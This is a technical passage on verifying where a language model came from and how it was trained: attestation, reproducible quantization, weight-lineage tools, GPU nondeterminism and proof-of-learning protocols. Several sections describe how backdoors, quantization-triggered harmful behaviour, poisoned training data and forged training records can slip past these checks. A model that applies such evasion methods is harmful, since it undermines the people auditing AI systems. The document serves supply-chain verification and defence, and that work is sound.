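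2. **Transformation attestation.** The job runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor mode that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can report what was loaded. When the job ends, the client signs a record of the files, the settings and the measured system, using a key that the TEE generated.
3. **Provenance chain.** The client checks each input's attestation and puts its digest in the new one.
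4. **Transparency log.** The client submits the attestation to a log, which also stores the expected digests of approved files and system components. Each pipeline can have its own Merkle tree that includes the root of the tree before it, which keeps searches short.

A verifier checks the signatures and expected digests, then the TEE's reports, and then follows the chain as far back as its policy requires.

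The team built a prototype on Kubeflow with Intel TDX, a TEE that isolates a whole virtual machine. The client runs in a separate container next to the training code, so existing pipelines need few changes. It writes records in C2PA's format and stores them in a modified version of Rekor, Sigstore's log. Existing tools for making C2PA records of models were so poor that the team wrote its own library of about 2,300 lines.

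Spoczynski and colleagues tested the prototype on two fine-tuning jobs. One adapted BERT, an early language model. The other adapted Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B versions of a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. Training took less than 8% longer, mostly because of the time spent generating records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel checks cut it by up to half.

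This is encouraging for small jobs, but the team calls the measurements preliminary. It also says that support for attesting GPUs was still lacking, and it leaves training across several TEEs to future work. Larch's run on 16 H100 GPUs would need both capabilities, as would any large pretraining run.

The security claims are also untested, since Spoczynski and colleagues argue from the design and report no attempted attacks. Their claim that the log allows a verifier to detect undeclared dependencies seems too strong, because the log contains only what the client detected. For convenience, the prototype puts the verifier in the same container as the client, so a bank that distrusts the provider would have to run the verifier itself.

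### Steps that anyone can repeat

The bank has to trust a platform or its hardware for the two post-training steps, unless cryptographic proofs like those in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) become practical. The later steps involve no training, so anyone with the inputs can, in principle, rerun them and compare digests.

Format conversion is the easiest of the three steps to trace. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) converted the developer's checkpoint of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, to a 16-bit GGUF file. Working on a different machine, they twice produced exactly the bytes that another publisher had released. They tested only one model this way. A newer converter produced the same weights with different metadata, which would change the digest of the whole file. A verifier can hash the weights separately to avoid this problem, but should still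 check the metadata, because it includes the template that turns a user's messages into the model's input.

A merge should also repeat exactly if the software, number format and hardware are the same. The documentation for Tinker, a fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines, describes a function that merges an adapter and can quantize the result in the same call. By default, it quantizes on a GPU if it finds one and on the CPU otherwise, so an attestation that recorded only the command would not show which was used.

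Quantization is more delicate. A 4-bit quantizer divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight w as a whole number q from 0 to 15, so that

w ≈ sq + m

where s and m are a scale and an offset for the block. The quantizer searches for values that make the total error small. Two candidates can be nearly tied, and then a tiny rounding difference decides between them. Some processors calculate ab + c as one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. A compiler setting controls this.

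Liu and Tsai quantized one file on an Apple M4 and on an x86 Linux machine. Each machine produced the same bytes in ten consecutive runs, but the two machines' outputs differed for three of the four formats tested. Turning off the combined operation made the outputs match for all four. This barely affected quality, as perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 10.750 instead of 10.744, which is within the margin of error.

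They then tried to reproduce eight files from four popular repositories, and the results depended heavily on what they knew:

| Information used | Files reproduced exactly |
|---|---|
| Software release, calibration file and format name from the repository | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the precision of each weight matrix and the right compiler setting | 7 of 8 on x86, 5 of 8 on the Apple machine |

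The file that never matched came from an older release of llama.cpp, which adapted to the processor it was compiled on. Two of the failures on the Apple machine were trivial, because the files differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros.

The attestation should include a separate digest for the calibration file, which records which weights matter most when the model processes sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, and none of its 186 entries matched the published version exactly. Quantizing with the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (its separate blocks of weights). Larch should therefore keep the original file rather than rely on recreating it.

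Publishers rarely disclose enough to trace a model through these steps. Among 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, Liu and Tsai found none that recorded the build environment, and GGUF has no field for it. But up to 148 had the source weights and any calibration file available, so adding a few lines about the build environment to an attestation could make many of these models checkable.

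A bank needs the rebuilt file's digest to match exactly, because a near match doesn't rule out tampering. Liu and Tsai found that harmless differences between machines could hide random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, which would be 16 million in Larch's model. More targeted changes to the model's embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) evaded their statistical test altogether.

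### Why the quantized file needs its own tests

Even an exact match shows only that the 4-bit file is a faithful quantization of the 16-bit one, not that the two models behave alike. If a block's scale is 0.01 and preference training moves a weight from 0.031 to 0.034, quantization rounds both values to 0.03. Across billions of weights, this rounding can weaken something the model learned late in training, such as when to refuse a request, while leaving its general ability nearly intact.

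An attacker can also cause this problem deliberately. Liu and Tsai cite earlier research on full-precision models prepared so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantization. They say rebuilding cannot detect this attack, because the quantizer worked correctly and every digest will match.

Larch should therefore rerun its evaluations on the 4-bit file and sign the results together with that file's digest. The evaluations should include safety tests, because safety behaviour could change even if general benchmark scores barely move.

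### Base models declared on hubs

Most models have no chain. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, an uploader can name one or more repositories in the "base_model" field. The hub infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized copy, unless the uploader specifies this. A repository name identifies a model less reliably than a digest because the repository's owner can replace the files later. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that the field is optional and that nobody verifies it.

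*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found this field on 568,496 of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models, or 29.6%. Some of the rest are base models, which have no parent to declare. Only 7.1% of models listed a training dataset. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that over 60% of models on the site had no model card, the page on which a publisher describes a model.

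### Finding a model's parent from its weights

When nobody kept records, an investigator can compare the weights themselves. Training begins from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they have the same architecture and similar data. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only slightly. A simple comparison treats the weights of each model as a long list of numbers, x and y, and calculates the cosine between them:

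cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

A score near 1 suggests that two models share an origin, and a score near 0 suggests that they don't. In one of Bin Adil and Aamir's tests, a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Their tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes instead of downloading 15 gigabytes.

The signal can survive a lot of further training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) detected the link between Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. If the weights are secret, an investigator can use the method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), which sends both models random prompts and checks whether their next words agree more often than those of unrelated control models.

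Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* (2026) packages several such comparisons. It first compares the models' configuration files. If those don't settle the question, it combines five measurements of the weights, including the cosine-like comparison above and the distances between token embeddings. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports results for 111 pairs of models, 55 of them related. The kit classified 96.4% of the 111 pairs correctly, with a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%, which works out to three related pairs missed and one unrelated pair wrongly matched.

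According to its documentation, Cisco chose the weight of each measurement using a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one used to measure that accuracy, so the kit may do worse on new models. A rate of one false match in 56 unrelated pairs would also mean two or three false matches in each scan of a model against the kit's database of about 150 base models. The real rate is probably lower, since Cisco deliberately picked difficult pairs.

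The configuration check is a bigger problem because the kit reports a "Confirmed Match" without using the weights when two configuration files match closely enough. A model trained from scratch on a copied architecture could get that verdict. This conflicts with Cisco's own definition of model provenance, which requires that weights be derived from another model's and excludes merely sharing an architecture. An investigator should look at the weight score, which the kit reports separately.

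Bin Adil and Aamir's tool made no errors on 13 derived models and 107 unrelated pairs, but that is a small test. They also handle merges of several models, which are common on hubs. Most merging methods roughly take a weighted average of the parents, so the merged weights y satisfy

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₖxₖ, with α₁ + … + αₖ = 1

and the tool solves for the proportions. For Monarch-7B, whose publisher had disclosed proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The investigator has to supply the list of possible parents, though, and if the true parent isn't on it the answer can be misleading.

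None of these methods can recover what an attestation would have recorded. Two models with similar weights could be parent and child, or both could descend from a third. The weights don't identify the fine-tuning data or the person who did the work. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that at 4 bits or fewer, the noise from quantization looks much like light fine-tuning, so the bank couldn't use their tool to determine whether someone had slightly retrained Larch's model before quantizing it. Weight comparisons also can't detect distillation, in which a new model learns from another's outputs, if the new model started from its own random weights. Cisco's definition of provenance includes distillation, so its kit can't find every link the definition covers.

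Comparing behaviour may pick up some of those influences but makes them hard to separate. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, studied NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which started from Alibaba's Qwen weights. For each model, they looked at which other models were most similar to it:

| Nemotron models by origin | Qwen share of similar models, by weights | Qwen share, by behaviour |
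|---|---|---|
| Started from Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Started from NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Started from Meta's Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

NVIDIA's own models had no unusual similarity to Qwen in their weights, but they did behave somewhat like Qwen. Training on text that Qwen generated could explain this, as could differences between the two catalogues. Chang and colleagues don't claim to know which.

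These ambiguities matter when a developer is accused of copying a model. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between one pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B, compared with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated models. Huawei denied copying. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

A weight comparison is probably most useful to the bank for testing a claim that Larch has already signed. If Larch's attestation lists base-8b as the starting point and the weights look unrelated to it, something is wrong with the attestation. If they look related, the bank has some evidence for that claim, but it still has only Larch's platform to rely on for the training data.

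## Why rerunning a training job rarely gives the same weights

If Larch had released an ordinary program with a reproducible build, the bank might not have to rely on anyone else's platform. It could rebuild the program from the same source code, using the same tools and instructions. A matching digest would show that the original platform added nothing that the bank's own build didn't.

A rebuilder is someone who repeats builds to check them. Several independent rebuilders can work on the same release, and a user might accept it only if, say, three out of four get the published digest. An attacker would then have to compromise several organisations in the same way. In the SolarWinds case, a rebuild on a clean machine would have lacked the implant, so its digest would have differed from the published one. Rebuilding doesn't help against malicious source code or a compromised compiler that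 every rebuilder uses.

Reproducible builds took years of work because timestamps, file order and folder names used to end up in finished programs, so builds differed even when no one had tampered with them. Training has some similar problems, such as random seeds, which a developer can fix easily, but the arithmetic is much harder to control.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of the numbers in a model in floating-point formats, which keep a limited number of digits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so near 100 million the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. This makes the order of addition matter:

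(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, 100,000,001 rounds back to 100,000,000 before the subtraction. Training consists mostly of long sums like this, since each entry in a matrix product is the sum of thousands of smaller products. A GPU splits the sum into parts, adds up each part and then combines the totals. Anything that changes the split can change the last digits of the result.

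Parallel computing makes results vary only when something changes the order of operations. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times and gets the same bits each time.

Differences in timing can change the weights. Some operations let each part of the chip add its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition, and therefore the result, can differ between two runs on one machine. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao et al., 2026) notes that this is common in the backward pass of attention, part of the calculation of how each weight should change. Autotuning software also times several kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU, and picks the fastest, so the choice of kernel can differ from one run to the next.

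Many kernels also split their sums differently depending on how many examples they process together. Rhyner and colleagues tested this by giving 32 questions to Qwen3-8B with PyTorch's deterministic mode switched on. The answers repeated exactly when the model received one question at a time, but 3 of the 32 changed when it received four at a time, and 7 changed when the model was also split across four GPUs.

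Different chips add further variation. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed also gives different random numbers on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU.

Changing the number of machines affects both the arithmetic and the data. Each machine computes a gradient, the suggested change to the weights, from its share of the examples. The order in which communication software adds up these gradients depends partly on the number of GPUs and the layout of the network. Conventional data loaders also arrange the examples differently when the number of workers changes. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a loader that keeps the batches the same, but this does not prevent the differences in arithmetic.

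### How small differences grow

Suppose two copies of a model have almost identical weights, and δₜ is the difference between them at step t. Under the simplest training rule, with learning rate η,

δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηH)δₜ

where I is the identity matrix and H is a matrix that describes how the loss curves. In directions where the loss curves upwards, the difference usually shrinks. In directions where it curves downwards, the difference grows with every step. At 1% growth per step, a difference of one part in ten million would reach the size of the weights themselves after about 1,600 steps. Real growth is less regular and eventually levels off, but a large training run has many thousands of steps.

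Low-precision formats make this worse because a tiny difference can change which value a number rounds to, as in quantization. When Rhyner and colleagues moved a model from two GPUs to four, 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed in MXFP4 (a 4-bit format) as in BF16 (a common 16-bit training format).

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B-Base was trained for 200 steps in MXFP4. Every 40 steps, the run stopped and resumed with a different number of GPUs or a different division of the work. Its loss diverged from that of an uninterrupted run at step 41, immediately after the first change, and the gap reached 4.2%. A run that stopped and resumed on the same single GPU matched the uninterrupted one exactly. Restarts are therefore harmless if the checkpoint is complete and nothing else changes, but a job that loses a machine may have to resume with a different layout.

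Moving from AMD's MI350X to NVIDIA's GB200 had a larger effect. The losses differed from the first step onward, by a median of 0.75% on educational web pages and 1.19% on source code, with peaks of 13% and 20%. Each step used only 4,096 tokens, so the peaks would probably be lower with the large batches of a real run. The experiments were also too short to show how much the final weights or benchmark scores of two full runs would differ. Even similar losses wouldn't show that the weights were similar, because models with very different weights can have nearly the same loss.

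### Making training repeatable

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, where a job gives the same result every time on the same machine, from bitwise reproducibility, where it also gives the same result on different hardware. An independent rebuilder usually needs bitwise reproducibility, but most training frameworks offer only determinism.

AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* distinguishes fixing the seeds, which adds little overhead, from a bitwise-deterministic mode, which can slow training. Rhyner and colleagues list a 2% overhead for Megatron's deterministic mode, but their own measurements on AMD chips imply that PyTorch's mode made at least one job about a third slower. Developers have their own reasons to accept the slowdown. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, compares runs bit by bit to find faults in large training jobs, because the loss is too noisy to show where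 a fault began.

Getting the same results on different hardware requires more control. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn that performs each sum in the same order on every chip. It adds the terms for each entry in a matrix product one after another, but can still calculate different entries in parallel because they don't affect each other. In single-GPU tests using 32-bit arithmetic, training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with RepOps took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on a T4, which has less memory.

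Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, later used RepOps for an entire pretraining run on 48 H100 GPUs. They made every chip treat tiny numbers as zero, calculated each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, and fixed the order of the data regardless of the cluster's size. The 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens in about a month. The software ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than ordinary PyTorch, depending on the number of machines. The 5.2 figure is for the full cluster and excludes hashing the model's state at every step. With hashing, as in the actual run, the full cluster was 6.7 times slower.

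Partly because of this slowdown, the model was trained on only a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it scored worse on benchmarks. The team used 8-bit arithmetic to save time, and the loss drifted about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit version, or a 22% difference in perplexity.

Rhyner and colleagues avoid the need for a fixed order by making the sums exact. MXFP4 values are small whole numbers multiplied by powers of two. Let aₖ and bₖ be the two rows of numbers that the chip multiplies together, written as whole-number multiples of a common unit. If

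Σ|aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴

then every partial sum fits in the 24 significant digits of a 32-bit number. Nothing rounds, so every order of addition gives the same answer. On educational web text, 99.2% of matrix-product outputs met this condition. Their system, CertiSum, checks a cheap upper bound on the sum and uses slower exact arithmetic where the check fails or would rarely succeed.

In 200-step runs, CertiSum produced identical weights and optimizer states on AMD and NVIDIA chips, and across changes of layout on AMD chips. At the larger input sizes tested, each step took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than in ordinary MXFP4 training. This overhead is far lower than that of RepOps. However, the tests used at most four GPUs, and the method depends on MXFP4's low precision.

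Batch-invariant kernels, which Thinking Machines Lab developed for inference, split a sum the same way whatever the batch size. Rhyner and colleagues list a slowdown of 1.6 to 2.1 times. These kernels cover only the forward pass, so they can help a verifier repeat a model's answers but not its training. But they are useful in reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own answers. vLLM's *Reproducibility* combines them with Megatron's deterministic mode to repeat such a run bit for bit. This requires the user to remove a fast attention library and make the GPUs always combine their results by the same method.

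### Hawkeye's copy of GPU arithmetic

All these methods require the trainer to change its software before the run. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the GPU's calculations unchanged and reproduces them on a CPU. This requires knowing exactly how an NVIDIA GPU adds and rounds numbers in its Tensor Cores, the parts of the chip that multiply matrices. NVIDIA doesn't fully document this, so the team worked it out from the chips' outputs on carefully chosen inputs.

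To find the order in which the chip adds numbers, researchers had it add 16 products and a running total. They set some of these terms to about plus or minus a million, so that they summed to zero, and the rest to about a millionth. If the chip adds the large terms together first, they cancel and the small ones remain unchanged. Otherwise, rounding may wipe out some of the small ones. The researchers compared each answer with the one they got after setting the large terms to zero, and repeated this for every possible group of large terms. Other tests measured the chip's precision and determined how it rounds.

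Ampere chips, such as the A100, add the running total to the first eight products, then add the other eight, and keep 24 binary digits. Hopper chips, such as the H100, add everything at once and keep 25. Both cut off the extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

The team's simulators matched the GPUs in all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. The tests covered Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace chips and the FP16, BF16 and FP8 formats. The team has not yet reproduced attention or a whole training step, and one of its examples suggests why this will be harder. A short sum gave 0 on an L40S (Ada Lovelace) and 0.0020 on an A100 (Ampere), even though the team found that both architectures add in the same way and its rules for the A100 also give 0. The difference may therefore have come from the kernels, whose order of addition a verifier would also need to know.

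The simulators are also slow. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, they took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. At that rate, repeating the matrix arithmetic for one 8,192-token sequence from Larch's fine-tuning run would take about 38 hours.

| Remedy | What can change without affecting the result | Largest demonstration | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic mode | Nothing, but the same job repeats exactly | Training | 2% for Megatron, more in some PyTorch jobs |
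| Batch-invariant kernels | Batch size | Inference | 1.6 to 2.1 times slower |
| RepOps | Type of chip and size of cluster | Training on 400 billion tokens | 5.2 to 6.8 times slower, without hashing |
| CertiSum | Chip vendor and layout | 200 training steps | 11.8% to 60.5% more time per step at larger input sizes |
| Hawkeye | Type of chip used for checking | Single matrix products | None for the trainer, but very slow checks |

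### Three standards of agreement

Someone who reruns Larch's training can compare the results by three standards, which support different conclusions.

| Standard | Test | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bitwise | The digests are equal | The declared inputs and process produce exactly these weights |
| Within a tolerance | The weights or gradients differ by less than a set limit | Any undeclared change had a small effect on the numbers compared |
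| Statistical | The model's scores fall within the range of honest reruns | The model performs like an honestly trained one on those tests |

Software rebuilders check that the rebuilt output matches the original bit for bit. If a rerun training job gives identical weights, any undeclared data made no difference to them. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because either a hidden dataset or an unrecorded driver update could cause it. The verifier therefore needs a complete record of the data, its order, the software and the layout.

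Allowing a tolerance for rounding differences lets the trainer use ordinary software. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets its tolerance by running the same training on different GPUs and measuring how far the gradients differ. In tests with fixed training settings, this tolerance wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. Such tolerances work best on short stretches of training, before the differences grow.

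For a full run with ordinary software, the statistical standard may be the only realistic one. Suppose the bank reran Larch's job ten times, and the resulting models scored between 70.6% and 71.4% on a test of customer questions. If Larch's released model scored 71.1%, that score would give the bank no reason to doubt that Larch used the declared recipe. But a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase could leave the score unchanged.

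### What a tolerance can hide

A tolerance limits the size of an undeclared change but not its purpose. Suppose rounding moves an honest model's weights a distance ε in a random direction. Let f be one of the model's outputs, such as the probability that it refuses a certain request, and let |∇f| measure how strongly f responds to changes in the weights. For a model with n weights, the rounding typically changes f by about

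ε|∇f| / √n

An attacker who chooses the direction can move the weights the same distance and change f by ε|∇f|. For Larch's 8 billion weights, √n is about 89,000, so the deliberate change has roughly 89,000 times the effect of the accidental one. The actual ratio is probably smaller because rounding errors aren't perfectly random. Even so, a check that measures only distance couldn't distinguish the two changes.

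Small changes can also add up if a verifier checks each segment of a run separately, starting from Larch's own checkpoint, because every segment may then deviate by up to ε. Over 1,000 segments, random drifts of size ε would typically add up to about 32ε, while deliberate shifts in one direction could reach 1,000ε.

A stricter limit would allow less of this but reject more honest work. Even at a false rejection rate of 0.5% per segment, an honest trainer would have a 39% chance of failing at least one of 100 independent checks.

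Su and colleagues try to leave attackers less room by comparing the whole distribution of gradient differences, because a single distance can hide a large change to a few values. They tested this against an attacker who knew the limit and stayed within it while trying to alter chosen predictions. None of the attacks succeeded, whereas each of three earlier methods failed in at least one setting. However, Su and colleagues don't claim to detect every change within the limit, and a stronger attack might succeed.

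## Checking a training record by rerunning parts of it

A full rerun of Larch's job would probably end with different weights, but a short rerun from a saved checkpoint should stay close to the original. So the bank could ask Larch for a training transcript (the checkpoints, data order, seeds and settings saved during the run) and use it to rerun a few segments of the training. This takes less computation than repeating the whole job, and the bank doesn't have to trust the platform that ran it.

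### What the trainer saves and the verifier replays

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a protocol of this kind for two situations. In one, the owner of a stolen model wants to prove who trained it. In the other, a company pays somebody else to train a model and wants to check the work. The protocol has five steps:

1. The trainer saves a checkpoint every s steps. For each step, it also records which examples were in the batch, a digest of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
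2. The trainer encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. Nobody can then copy the record and claim to have had it first.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the model was new, they should look like random draws from the distribution the trainer stated, which a standard statistical test can check. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
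4. The verifier measures the distance between each checkpoint and the next. For each epoch, it selects the Q segments in which the weights moved farthest.
5. For each selected segment, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, trains for s steps on the recorded examples, and compares its result W′ with the recorded checkpoint W. The segment passes if the distance between W′ and W is at most δ.

Without the third step, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. The verifier selects the largest movements because honest updates tend to be small, so a forger who took a shortcut would probably leave a large movement somewhere.

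The tolerance δ has to allow for rounding, and the right value depends on the hardware, the model and the segment length. Jia and colleagues suggest the average size of a few training updates as one rule of thumb. This is fairly loose, since it leaves room for a dishonest trainer to add about one extra update per segment.

Storage is the main burden for the trainer. Suppose the model that Larch trained from scratch over 80,000 steps has 8 billion parameters. A full checkpoint, including the optimizer state, is about 112 gigabytes, so saving one every 100 steps would require about 90 terabytes. Saving one every 1,000 steps would require only about 9 terabytes but make each replay ten times longer. With 100-step segments, replaying the ten segments with the largest movements takes 1,000 steps, or 1.25% of the run. The protocol sets the number of checks per epoch, and language models often see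 most of their pretraining data only once, so the model might get only these ten checks.

Larch could keep its data private until the verifier selects the segments, then reveal only the examples in them. If the verifier replays a fraction r of each of E epochs, it can expect to see this share of the dataset:

1 − (1 − r)ᴱ

A verifier that reruns 10% of each epoch would see about 41% of the training data over five epochs. That might be too much for a company whose data includes confidential customer conversations.

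### How forged records pass

Proof-of-learning is secure only if forging a record takes at least as much work as honest training. Jia and colleagues supported this assumption by showing that running training backwards from the finished weights takes at least as much work as running it forwards. Later papers, cited in *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), showed that the assumption is false because an attacker can construct passing records with less work than honest training.

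A forger only needs to produce a series of checkpoints in which each segment the verifier replays ends within δ of the next checkpoint, which doesn't require running training backwards. The forger also knows that the verifier will replay the largest movements, so they can keep the false ones small.

A trainer who does all the work can also use the tolerance to change what the model learns. Keeping fewer checkpoints saves storage but makes the segments between them longer. Longer segments require a larger δ, which lets an attacker deviate further without failing the check. Su and colleagues tested this with a distance check modelled on proof-of-learning. Their attacker tried to change Qwen3-4B's predictions on chosen examples while staying within the limit. The attack never worked with one-step segments, but it succeeded in 31% of cases with 400-step segments and in every case with 2,000-step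 segments. On ResNet-152, an image classifier, it succeeded in 60% of cases even with one-step segments.

### How many segments to check

A verifier can stop a forger from predicting the checks by choosing segments at random. Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false, the verifier replays k of them, and every false segment fails when replayed. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

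| Share of segments that are false | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

If a fraction f of the segments is false, a verifier needs roughly 3/f checks for a 95% chance of detection. This rule doesn't hold when only one segment is false. A verifier that replays k different segments out of 100,000 has a k/100,000 chance of finding the false one, so it would need to replay 95,000 segments for a 95% chance. That takes nearly as much computation as repeating the whole run.

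Random checks are good at catching a trainer who skipped a tenth of the work to save money, but much worse at catching one who made a small, deliberate change. In one of Su and colleagues' experiments, altering 100 of 10,000 training steps was enough to change a model's prediction on a chosen example, while its overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The chance of catching an attacker also depends on where the false steps are. Suppose a run of 10,000 steps is divided into 100 segments of 100 steps each. If an attacker scatters 100 false steps at random, about 63 segments will contain at least one, and rerunning three segments chosen at random will catch the attacker 95% of the time. If the attacker puts all 100 in the same segment, three checks will catch them only 3% of the time.

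These figures assume that the trainer has committed to every checkpoint before anyone knows which segments the verifier will replay. If the verifier derived its choice from the record's digest alone, a trainer could change an irrelevant byte, see which segments came up, and repeat until the checks missed all the false ones. With a 5% chance of escaping on each attempt, this would take about 20 tries. The choice should therefore also depend on a random number that someone else publishes after the commitment.

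Nguyen and colleagues point out a similar problem with announcing a fixed number of checks one epoch at a time. After the last check is announced, the trainer can fabricate the rest of the run without risk of being checked. They suggest deciding independently at random whether to check each segment, so that the trainer can't use earlier selections to predict later ones.

As with a platform's segment statements, the verifier must also check that the digests link the segments into one run ending at the released model. Otherwise, Larch could submit an accurate record of one run and release a model trained in another.

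### A memorization test for the declared data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses a narrower question than proof-of-learning does, which is what data produced a model. It defines a Proof-of-Training-Data as any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier what that data was. In the paper's version, the trainer first commits to a random seed in a way the verifier can check, which makes it harder to choose randomness that suits a forgery.

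The verifier can then test whether the model has briefly memorized the declared data. A model tends to predict text it has just seen a little better than similar text it hasn't seen yet, and this advantage fades as training continues.

Suppose Larch's transcript places a conversation between the 40th and 41st checkpoints. The bank can measure the loss on that conversation at both checkpoints, and do the same for similar conversations that the transcript places later. If Larch used the conversation at that point, the loss on it should have fallen more than the loss on the others. One conversation gives a noisy result, but the bank can average over thousands. Measuring the loss takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on the same text, and small rounding differences hardly matter.

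Rerunning parts of the training could expose a trainer who claimed to have used a licensed archive but trained on something else. Choi and colleagues report that their procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those then known from proof-of-learning research.

Although the memorization test gives useful evidence that a run used certain data, it gives very weak evidence that the run used nothing else. If Larch trained on every declared conversation and also on a thousand poisoned ones, the declared conversations would still show the expected drop in loss. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that the method rarely detected added data. Su and colleagues applied a version of the test to their attack on Qwen3-4B, and the attack succeeded in 86% of cases with or without the test.

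The protocol also doesn't apply when the data isn't fully known before training, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes. This rules out reinforcement learning.

### Searching for the first disputed step

Random checks will usually miss a single false step among 100,000, but a second complete run can find it. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) and *Verde* (Arun and colleagues) use this idea in dispute protocols. When two parties disagree about the result of a training job, they search for the first step at which their records differ, and a referee recomputes only that step.

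Suppose an auditor repeats Larch's 80,000-step run and gets a different final digest. Both parties have committed to the digests of their checkpoints. They agree on the starting weights but not on the final ones, so the referee asks for their digests at step 40,000. If these match, the first disagreement comes later. Otherwise, it comes at that step or earlier. The referee keeps halving the range until, after at most 17 rounds, it finds a single step whose starting point both parties accept and whose result they dispute. The referee runs that step and rules against any party whose digest doesn't match.

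Both parties can save every 1,000th checkpoint instead of all 80,000. They can find the disputed stretch in seven rounds, then rerun it and find the exact step in ten more.

Rerunning one training step of an 8-billion-parameter model is still a lot of work for a referee with little computing power. In Verde, the parties continue the search inside the disputed step, which consists of many operations, such as matrix products, in a fixed order. If the step has 10,000 operations, another 14 rounds are enough to find the first disputed one, and the referee recomputes only that operation.

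This only works if honest parties get identical bits. Otherwise, the search would end at a harmless rounding difference, and the referee might rule against an honest party. Verde relies on RepOps, the library that performs each sum in the same order on every chip. In the protocol by Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer instead records how it rounded its intermediate results, so that the auditor can round the same way. Su and colleagues calculate that this method would have 4.75 times the verification overhead of their own system and need about 1,150 times as much storage. But they compared the two on a job that trained only a small part of a model, which favours their system because the rounding log has to cover the rest of the model as well.

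A dispute protocol gives the right answer if at least one party is honest, even if all the others collude. But somebody has to repeat the entire run, which at least doubles the computation. If nobody does, a false result stands. Challengers may also lose interest if cheating is rare and they earn money only by exposing it.

Confidential data is another obstacle because a challenger needs access to all of it. Some protocols use a program on a blockchain as the referee, but that doesn't help because blockchains don't keep data confidential by themselves (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*).

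### OVIG's committee and deposit

Three systems from 2026 try to make partial reruns practical. OVIG, by Su and colleagues, is for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. The customer publishes the starting model, data, settings and tolerance. The provider trains the model, keeps a checkpoint at the end of each interval, and records a Merkle root of these checkpoints on a blockchain. Public randomness then selects some intervals, and each member of a committee replays them. The provider gets paid if all the selected intervals pass, and loses a deposit if the committee rejects any.

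The committee compares gradients instead of weights because the training software limits and scales each update, which can shrink a deviation's effect on the weights. In tests, OVIG detected every replayed interval in which the provider had skipped a tenth of a batch, reused an old gradient, secretly used lower precision or altered the input data. The differences were typically at least 700 times the tolerance.

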